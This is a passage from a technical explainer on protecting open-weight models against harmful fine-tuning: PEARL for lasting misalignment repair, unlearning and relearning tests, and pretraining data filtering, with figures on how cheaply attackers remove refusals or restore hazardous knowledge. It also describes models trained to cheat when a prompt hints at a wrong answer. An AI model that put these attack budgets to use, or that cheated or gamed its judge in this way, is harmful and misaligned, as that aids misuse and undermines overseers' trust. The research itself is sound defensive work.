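They suspected that the repaired model had learned to start well but not to recover from a bad start. Their method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), trains it to recover:

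1. Before the repair, the misaligned model writes 50 answers to each safety prompt. A judge picks out the misaligned ones, and the researchers save them. At least one answer qualified for 96% of the prompts.
2. The model may first get one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the good answers.
3. During reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt from the beginning and also continues from two saved bad answers, cut off at random points within the first 40 tokens. It writes eight continuations from each of the three starting points.
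4. The judge scores only the new text. Training makes a continuation more likely if it scored above average for its starting point, and less likely if it scored below.

For a continuation with reward $r$, the size of the push depends on

$$A = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\,-2,\,2\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from the same starting point, and the clip limits extreme values. Comparing each continuation only with others from the same starting point keeps the easy cases, in which the model starts from a clean prompt, from drowning out the hard ones.

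The table shows how often each repaired model gave misaligned answers as the researchers retrained it on insecure code. GRPO is the same kind of reinforcement learning without the bad openings. "Supervised recovery" uses the bad openings but trains the model to imitate a fixed good continuation. GRPO and PEARL both include the optional first pass of fine-tuning.

| Model | Before retraining | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
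|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Supervised recovery | 1.6% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Original GPT-OSS-20B | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |

PEARL made the model far more resistant to the insecure code than OpenAI's original. The bad openings alone can't explain this, because supervised recovery also used them, and its effect faded almost as badly as that of ordinary fine-tuning. General ability fell only slightly, from 55.2% accuracy on MMLU-Pro for the original model to 53.3%.

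GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the final scores, so PEARL might have learned to score well with that judge alone. To check this, He and colleagues used three other judges, and PEARL's rate never rose above 1.4% with any of them. On 48 further questions, the rate was 2.0% after 18,000 examples, compared with 10.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

PEARL needs more computation than the alternatives. Saving the bad answers means generating and judging 25,000 of them for 500 prompts, and the reinforcement learning then samples up to three times as many answers as GRPO with the same group size. The researchers also tested GRPO with 24 answers per prompt, the same number as PEARL, to see whether the extra sampling explained the benefit. Without the first pass of fine-tuning, misalignment after 18,000 examples was 3.2% for GRPO with eight answers, 1.5% with 24, and 0.1% for PEARL. The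 last two figures correspond to about twelve misaligned answers and one, out of 800 in each test. More sampling accounts for a good part of the improvement over GRPO, but not all of it.

The retraining used 18,000 examples in batches of 128, or about 140 gradient steps. That was enough to make the original model badly misaligned, but it is fewer than the 500 steps in TAR's standard tests.

He and colleagues did not design PEARL for an adversary who chooses the attack. Retraining on the insecure code simulates someone who has the original bad data, but the researchers chose the data and the training method in advance. They tried three learning rates, and PEARL remained the most resistant on this task, but unlike Hossain and colleagues, they did not search for the most damaging attack. They measured malicious answers to ordinary questions, which insecure code teaches only indirectly. It is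 unknown whether PEARL would protect refusals against training on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers.

A second experiment used a fault that the retraining data taught directly. The researchers trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen it. They measured how often a model switched to the hinted answer on questions it had answered correctly without the hint. For GPT-OSS-20B, ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 hinted questions with correct answers cut this rate from 70.3% to 5.9%, and PEARL cut it to 2.0%. Retraining on 2,000 examples of the original cheating data raised the rates to 35.5% and 21.8%, respectively. PEARL still did better, but it no longer came close to preventing the fault from returning.

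PEARL lost its advantage on the smaller Qwen3-4B. The model repaired with PEARL began with a lower cheating rate than the one repaired with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.6% against 3.9%, but both cheated about 7.5% of the time after 500 cheating examples. After 2,000, the model repaired with ordinary fine-tuning cheated less. He and colleagues think this is because the repair examples addressed the hint directly, which isn't possible for a fault with no identifiable trigger.

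## Unlearning knowledge and learning it again

A model trained to refuse certain questions still contains the answers, so anyone who removes the refusals gets the answers. Unlearning is training meant to remove the knowledge itself, so that the model cannot answer even after the refusals are removed. Relearning is the recovery of that knowledge through further training.

Refusal is a behaviour that the developer adds and the attacker removes, but in unlearning the developer removes knowledge and the attacker puts it back. If removal takes little data, this therefore helps the attacker when the target is refusal, and helps the developer when the target is knowledge, provided the knowledge stays out. The important measure for either safeguard is how much data the developer needs to install it compared with how much the attacker needs to undo it.

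Some methods described as unlearning mostly change whether a model complies with requests, rather than what it knows. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) presents one that cut Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with hazardous requests by 91.4%. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so someone who had already narrowed a problem down to a few options could still ask it which one was right.

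### The WMDP benchmark

Those multiple-choice questions come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public measure of hazardous knowledge that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 four-option questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. A test containing real weapons instructions would help attackers, so the questions cover precursors, neighbouring topics and components instead.

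Li and colleagues checked whether these questions are a fair proxy by testing two models on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. A low score is more informative, but it can also mislead. For example, the first TAR model did much better on biosecurity questions once researchers put them in a chat format.

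### Gradient ascent and RMU

Most unlearning methods use a forget set, which contains text about the unwanted subject, and a retain set of other text.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. For each passage $x$ in the forget set, the developer computes how to change the weights to make the passage more likely, then changes them the opposite way. This minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

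Training a model to lower the log-probability of the forget text has no natural end point, because a log-probability has no lower limit. The training can keep damaging the model long after it has lost the useful answers it was meant to forget. Developers therefore often add ordinary training on the retain set, a combination known as gradient difference. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts DPO by treating the forget text as a rejected answer with no preferred answer. Its gradient shrinks as the text becomes less likely.

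Li and colleagues published their own method with the benchmark. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations, as circuit breaking does:

1. Choose a layer partway through the model and a random vector $u$.
2. Run forget text through the model and penalise the distance between the layer's activations and $u$, scaled up by a constant $c$.
3. Run retain text through the model and penalise any change from the original activations.
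4. Update only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it.

If $h(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ and $h_0(t)$ its original value, the loss is

$$\sum_{t \in \text{forget}} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{t \in \text{retain}} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on preserving everything else. After training, a passage about growing viruses should produce much the same meaningless activations whatever it contains, which leaves the later layers little to work with. But those layers keep their original weights, along with any knowledge stored there.

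Li and colleagues tested an early version of their method, which steered towards a "novice" direction instead of a random one. It lowered the accuracy of Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3% on biosecurity questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. An automated search for jailbreaks failed on a larger unlearned model after 2,500 steps, although it had succeeded on the original in fewer than 50. Li and colleagues did not retrain the unlearned models in any of these tests, and they recommended unlearning mainly to companies that keep their weights private.

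### The cost in data and ability

Unlearning needs little data. The standard RMU recipe makes one pass over 600 articles, taken from a collection of about 25,000. Pal, Wang and colleagues found in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) that a random 5% of the forget set, or about 30 articles, worked almost as well with longer training. Using 1%, or about six articles, required more than 70 passes. That is at least about 420 article readings, compared with 600 in the standard recipe, so the smaller set reduces data far more than computation.

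Pal and colleagues attribute this to keywords, because a few high-impact words from the forget set accounted for much of the unlearning. The model may therefore be learning to react to a field's vocabulary while keeping the facts. Pal and colleagues also found that models unlearned on very small sets may be easier to retrain.

The loss of general ability varies widely. In tests by Li and colleagues, Zephyr's MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Llama 3.1 8B. Its score fell by 19%, from 65.1 to 52.8, when they targeted cybersecurity, and by 30%, to 45.5, when they targeted biosecurity. Both losses are well beyond a 10% limit.

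After unlearning, a model can keep a good average score and still lose accuracy in subjects related to the removed material. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) found that RMU cut Llama 3.1's accuracy on WMDP by 48% of its original value. Accuracy on virology, college biology and computer security, which many people study for good reasons, fell by 28%.

### Relearning tests and controls

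The obvious way to test unlearning is to fine-tune the model on some of the forgotten material and measure its accuracy. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports such a test on Zephyr. After NPO unlearning, training on 60 samples from the forget set brought biosecurity accuracy to 63%, close to the 65.5% that Li and colleagues had measured for the original model. With the paper's new defence, accuracy reached only 36%. The test doesn't show whether the 60 samples restored access to knowledge the model still had or taught it that knowledge again.

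A better test asks about facts that are absent from the retraining data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed one that works as follows:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split them into two sets, $T$ and $V$.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune the model on $T$ and test it on $V$.

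Learning that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 doesn't help anyone date an unrelated event, so if accuracy on $V$ returns, the information must still have been in the weights. The test also needs a control model that never had the knowledge and goes through the same fine-tuning. Any improvement in the control comes from something other than retained knowledge, such as practice with the question format.

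Deeb and Roger used 628 questions in $T$ and 157 in $V$, and measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

The experiments tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Much of the knowledge of historical dates still came back even when RMU was strong enough to push accuracy on other material down to 25%, the level of guessing.

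For the control, they invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these people reached at most 31.2% on $V$ after training on $T$. A recovery rate therefore stays well above zero even if unlearning erases everything. If $a_u$, $a_o$ and $a_n$ are the accuracies of the unlearned model, the original and the control after the same training, a fairer measure is

$$\frac{a_u - a_n}{a_o - a_n}.$$

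Suppose the original model scores 60% and the control scores 30%. A recovery rate of 88% then means that the unlearned model scores 52.8%. Subtracting the control's score from both models' scores gives a corrected recovery rate of 76%, so most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

Results differed for the invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery rates were below 35% for gradient difference and the wrong-answer method, though still high for RMU. If the original model scored close to 100% on this set, the control would have a similarly low rate, so these two methods may have erased nearly everything. Tests on recently taught facts can therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

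Recovery shows that the knowledge was hidden, but a failure to recover it doesn't prove erasure. Unlearning might hide each fact separately, in which case training on $T$ would not help recover $V$. The test also requires independent facts, so it can't easily assess a skill such as programming.

Building a good control is difficult. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to small models and trained matching copies without those facts. Some unlearned models closely matched these copies on the phrasings used in training, but on new phrasings they gave the forgotten facts roughly 17 times the probability expected of a model that had never learned them. Retraining a copy could also change the probability it gave a fact by a factor of about 2.5, so a small gap between an unlearned model and a single control may reflect only this variation.

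### Relearning from harmless data

An attacker may not need any hazardous text to restore unlearned knowledge. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning a model unlearned with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so RMU must have left most of that knowledge in place. Unlearning and reversing it both take very little data here, but anyone who holds the weights can reverse it after the developer has finished.

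A company could also restore the knowledge by accident while training on ordinary data. Researchers call this benign relearning, and they usually attributed it to the new data sharing a topic with the forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues argued that similarity of form matters more than a shared topic.

They used a dataset of questions about 200 fictitious authors, which a Llama 2 model had already learned by fine-tuning, and made the model unlearn ten of them. They then tried to recover the ten authors' full names with two kinds of harmless data. One set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, in the same wording, but about different authors. To measure similarity of form, they used

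$$1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. The questions about different authors scored 0.45 against the target questions, and those about the same authors scored 0.23.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about the same authors restored nothing, even though examples in that set contained the forgotten names. Training on the questions about different authors restored names within a few updates. NPO and a third unlearning method showed a similar pattern.

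Yoon and colleagues also re-examined BLUR, the benchmark on which the topic explanation is based. In BLUR, models were retrained with one pass through each dataset, so larger datasets led to more updates. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every dataset and took the best result from any point in retraining, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, retraining on "lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as retraining on passages about Harry Potter.

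If form is the problem, the developer can paraphrase the forget questions into many different structures before unlearning. Doing so made benign relearning less effective and did less harm to the model's other abilities. However, the main experiments concern facts taught by fine-tuning in a rigid format, and the birthday results suggest caution in applying the findings to hazardous knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger's test also uses the same format for $T$ and $V$, which may partly explain why it recovers so much.

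### Unlearning in less prominent directions

Xiao and colleagues offered a geometric explanation in May 2026. They ran the forget set through Llama 3.1 8B and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the model's activations varied most. A few directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but it reversed less of the change along minor directions.

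Their theory predicts that after $n$ steps of relearning, the reversed share of the change along direction $k$ is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction and $c$ is a constant. If $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1, 50 steps reverse 99% of the change. A direction with a hundredth of that variance loses only 5%. The derivation treats the model as approximately linear during training, so it is a guide to the pattern and can't predict how many steps an attack needs.

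Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains the model so that the outputs of its feed-forward blocks stop resembling the originals. Some versions also used CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the gradients. The table gives the results of Deeb and Roger's test on cybersecurity questions, which the original model answered with 57.6% accuracy.

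| Method | MMLU | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3 | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Adding MCU to plain RMU made little difference. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU lowered the final accuracy by another 5.6 points. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the gain during relearning fell from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but about half of that reduction comes from a higher starting accuracy.

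To test whether the choice of directions mattered, Xiao and colleagues also removed the same number of directions at random or from the middle of the ranking. Cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 37.6% with random directions removed and 36.9% with middle ones, compared with 31.6% for the dominant ones, while MMLU scores stayed within half a point of each other. This is good evidence that the dominant directions matter for cybersecurity. The gap on biosecurity was only about three points. It may be due to chance, because Deeb and Roger reported uncertainty of up to 5.5 points in their own test, and Xiao and colleagues used filtered versions of the same question sets.

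The best combination left biosecurity accuracy at 26.4% after relearning, barely above guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU. As with the first TAR results, these figures come from the method's developers.

### Resistance or damage

A model can also do badly after relearning because it no longer works. Ataee and Triantafillou addressed this problem in September 2026 with TRIAGE, which compares how an update affects the forget text, neighbouring subjects and general text. For each kind of text, they estimate how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight, using a simplified version of Fisher information. If $F$ lists those sensitivities before unlearning and $F'$ lists them afterwards, the size of the change is

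$$\frac{\lVert F - F' \rVert}{\lVert F \rVert}.$$

TRIAGE sorts updates into four classes. A "no-op" update changes almost nothing. A "partially localised" update affects the forget text more than neighbouring subjects. A "collateral dominant" update affects neighbouring subjects at least as much as the forget text, and a "globally destructive" update also affects general text.

They then retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a fixed budget. The table merges the two middle classes.

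| Type of update | Methods | WMDP accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Large change on forget text, little on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Large change everywhere | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

Gradient ascent regained almost nothing (last column), while RMU regained 27.4 points. This isn't evidence that gradient ascent resists relearning better, because it had severely damaged the model. The methods in the top row also regained almost nothing, because they had removed very little knowledge in the first place. Relearning results should therefore be reported with the accuracy before unlearning and a test of general ability.

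An ordinary ability test would have caught the wrecked models too, but TRIAGE also detects less visible changes. Unlearning with DPO changed the sensitivities by 17.8% on neighbouring subjects and 7.6% on the forget text, although accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell by only 6.6%. Ataee and Triantafillou don't know whether such changes cause harm that the accuracy tests miss. They also stress that a large change on the forget text doesn't prove that the knowledge was erased. The same method can fall into different classes on different models. RMU was partially localised on Llama 3.1 8B but a no-op on Qwen3-32B.

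### Distilling an unlearned model

A model that behaves as if it had never had some knowledge may still contain it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with small models of 100 million weights, one trained on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model, including on Korean text. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

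A randomly initialised model trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The old weights were evidently the problem, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the Korean with ordinary unlearning, then trained a new model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs, a step called distillation. The new model learned the English but little of the suppressed Korean. In some cases it resisted relearning nearly as well as a model trained only on filtered data, even at the attacker's best learning rate.

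Training a whole new model is expensive. A cheaper variant, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and repairs it by distillation. It starts the repair from

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old weights, so the model resists relearning better but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering means checking all of it.

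Those figures come from the experiments on languages and arithmetic. For hazardous knowledge, Lee and colleagues applied a weaker version of their method to Google's Gemma 2 2B, distilling on 0.015% as much text as the model was pretrained on. This slowed relearning on WMDP, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to the short distillation, though they didn't test a longer one on this model.

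If the 60% to 80% figure held for the larger Olmo 3 model, whose base took about 47 days to build, UNDO would take another four to five and a half weeks. It would add much less time for a developer that already planned to distil a large model into a cheaper one, since the only extra step would be removing the hazardous knowledge from the large model first.

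## Keeping knowledge out during pretraining

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model has already learned. Before pretraining, a developer can instead leave out the text that teaches that knowledge. An attacker who later gets the weights then has to teach the model the subject rather than just uncover hidden knowledge. That should take much more data, though published measurements of how much more vary widely.

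### Filtering documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using the biosecurity questions from WMDP as their main test. Pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so they put a cheap check in front of a more careful one:

1. A program counts how many terms from a blocklist appear in each document. Llama 3.3 70B compiled the list from the collection of about 25,000 articles that also supplies RMU's forget set. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.
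2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and rejects those that look hazardous. The others go back in.

Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. The whole filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

The researchers then pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The last stage, the final 50 billion tokens, contained more scientific and instructional text than the main stage. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist had flagged, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the last. A milder version used the classifier in the last stage and removed 5.0% of the documents there. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same number of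 tokens.

A model can score 46% on WMDP without knowing the subject, by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a harder test that hides the options and compares the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this test. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

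Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text, did about as well as filtering in these first tests. The two methods differed when the researchers retrained the models with two passes through the hazardous articles, a total of 305 million tokens in roughly 10,000 steps. They ran this attack twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The filtered models resisted it substantially, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over post-training defences.

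Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biosecurity scores, because those models had no hidden knowledge for the training to uncover.

#### Information in the prompt

Filtering a topic out of the pretraining data doesn't stop a model from using information about it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering stopped the models from using the abstract, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

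O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That seems fair for questions with a one-line answer and for models of this size, but it is less reassuring for a much stronger model that could combine dozens of papers into a plan.

They also tried going beyond filtering by mixing false information about biological threats into the last stage of pretraining. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the invented text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

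### Filtering tokens

Removing whole documents discards useful text along with the hazardous parts. An article about growing vegetables without soil might contain one sentence about salmonella, and a document filter can only keep or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove knowledge of medicine, as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology.

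A classifier labels each token as medical or not, taking into account the text on both sides of it. Rathi and Radford then compared two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training signal for predicting them. If $m_i$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, the loss is

$$-\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original token. This leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences but prevents the model from learning what medical words mean from context.

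When both methods damaged medical knowledge equally, filtering tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did. Token filtering also had a larger effect in bigger models. Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown, which is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. One output from a model trained on filtered tokens described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and these models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

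Even with a 7,000-fold slowdown, an attacker doesn't have to repeat most of the pretraining, because the filtered model has already learned English, biology and a good deal of general science and only has to learn the missing part. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to their pretraining, whichever safeguard they had.

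### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filters miss documents, and a model can piece together some of a subject from neighbouring ones. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, make use of the documents that a filter throws away. They also worked with medicine, and proceeded as follows:

1. Rank the documents by medical content and remove the highest-ranked ones until a fifth of all tokens are gone. This deliberately wide cut catches 99% of the medical documents, although more than half of the documents it removes are not medical.
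2. Pretrain on what remains.
3. After every 50 ordinary steps, take one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which make up 5% of the original tokens.

The extra steps use five times the current learning rate, except in the largest model, where they use three times the rate and suppression is weaker as a result. They add about 2% to the computation.

Gradient ascent tends to badly damage finished models, but when it is spread through pretraining, the ordinary training steps in between keep repairing the damage to everything except the targeted knowledge. The timing also affects how well the model resists attack. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to a finished model with 521 million weights, trained on filtered data, an attacker needed only 6% more tokens than with filtering alone. Spreading gradient ascent through pretraining raised the number of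 tokens needed more than thirteenfold.

Training software keeps a running record of recent gradients and uses it to shape each update. When the ordinary and suppression steps shared one record, the suppression looked much stronger, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of an attack. Sharing the record also made the model far worse at biology, and using separate records avoided most of that harm.

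To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until its loss on other PubMed text matched the unfiltered model's. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions. The last column is DETER's figure divided by the number of pretraining tokens, which was roughly 20 per weight for every model.

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER | DETER, share of pretraining |
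|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 0.010% |

The comparison favours RMU, because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to models they had already filtered, but RMU still added very little. At the largest size, restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as many tokens with DETER as with filtering alone, and 14 times as many as with RMU. DETER barely changed the largest model's loss on general text, and it harmed biology answers less than RMU or token filtering did.

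The paper's most encouraging result is that DETER's advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But the tokens needed to undo DETER grew only a little over fivefold, while the amount of pretraining grew ninefold, so an attack did not take more data relative to pretraining as the models got larger. The weaker suppression in the largest model may hide some of the growth, and the trend across the four sizes is uncertain because Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once.

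They also varied when suppression began. At 224 million weights, waiting until 60% of the way through pretraining made the models about two thirds more resistant. At 521 million weights, an early start kept about 85% of the late start's resistance and did less harm to biology knowledge. They suggest that a model has to develop separate representations of medicine and biology before suppression can target one without the other, and that larger models develop them sooner.

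### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in the other

In *Deep Ignorance*, document filtering resisted an attack with 305 million tokens. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, essentially the same defence lost its effect after 0.10 million tokens, or two to three gradient steps, which is about 3,000 times less data.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model. A model can get better at predicting such papers by learning how they are written, including their standard headings, stock phrases and statistics, without learning much medicine. Document filtering had also left only a small gap to close, since the largest filtered model's loss on PubMed text was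 just 0.21 above the unfiltered model's before any fine-tuning.

Glarou and Jaggi checked this by measuring how well their models answered medical questions once their loss on PubMed text had caught up. The table shows the results for models with 521 million weights. Each figure is the loss on the tokens of the correct answer minus the unfiltered model's loss, so zero would mean full recovery.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | When PubMed loss catches up |
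|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The filtered model had caught up on medical text but was slightly worse at medical questions than before the attack. A gap of 1.54 means that, on a geometric average, it gave each token of the right answer about a fifth of the probability the unfiltered model gave it. Measured by question answering, the attack had not undone the filtering at all, so the two studies conflict much less than they appear to from their headline numbers.

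RMU made the answers far worse than filtering did, but retraining brought them back almost exactly to the level of filtering alone. The fine-tuning apparently undid the unlearning but did not fill the knowledge gap left by filtering. DETER kept more of its effect, and by then its model had trained on about ten times as many PubMed tokens as the RMU model.

Glarou and Jaggi extended the attack on their largest model to about 16 million tokens. DETER still had a higher loss on medical answers than document filtering, but no longer had an advantage over token filtering. The benefit of suppression therefore also depends on the test.

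The subjects differ too. Medicine is a broad field that overlaps with biology, nutrition and everyday conversation, so a model trained without medical documents still picks up many medical terms. WMDP's questions cover narrower topics, such as which mutations appeared when a strain of bird flu became airborne in mammals. Nobody can work that out from general knowledge, and few documents mention it.

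The effects of model size and training are harder to judge. The larger study's unfiltered model had trained on 550 billion tokens and answered about half of the WMDP questions correctly. The smaller study's unfiltered model had trained on about 21 billion tokens and probably knew little medicine, so an attacker would have to restore little knowledge to match it. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models recover with proportionally less fine-tuning, which should have made the larger study's 6.9-billion-weight models easier to attack.

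The attacks also differed in thoroughness. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that reached the target soonest with each model, while O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate, though they tried to make their attacks strong. Someone who searched harder might need fewer than 305 million tokens. The best way to resolve these differences would be to run both tests on the same models, with the same subject and the same search for attack settings.

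### What an attack costs

O'Brien and colleagues stopped their attack after 305 million tokens, about 0.055% of the 550 billion their models trained on. In the attack on DETER, the model reached the attacker's target after 2.09 million tokens, about 0.010% of its pretraining data. Because one figure is a stopping point and the other is the point of success, the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

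Both attacks require little training. DETER's twentyfold gain over filtering is large in relative terms, but it only raises the number of gradient steps an attacker needs from two or three to about 50, on text that anyone can download. The longer attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very much, since anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

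The developer used more computation than the attacker in both *Deep Ignorance* and DETER. Full fine-tuning takes about as much computation per token as pretraining, so the two can be compared directly. The classifier in the *Deep Ignorance* filter used 0.83% of the training computation, about 15 times as much as the attack that followed. DETER's suppression steps used about 200 times as much computation as the attack that overcame them.

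O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be scarcer than computation for an attacker. Based on the cost of developing WMDP, they estimate that collecting such text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of experts' time, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort a useful set of hazardous texts would take. Their argument is strongest for knowledge that few people have written down, and weak for anything covered in openly published papers, such as the articles they used.

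Even so, filtering increases the amount of data an attack needs. A hundred harmful examples of 300 tokens each, or 30,000 tokens in total, would be enough to remove most refusals from many models. The filtered models resisted an attack that used 10,000 times as much text.

### Why filtering suits facts better than skills

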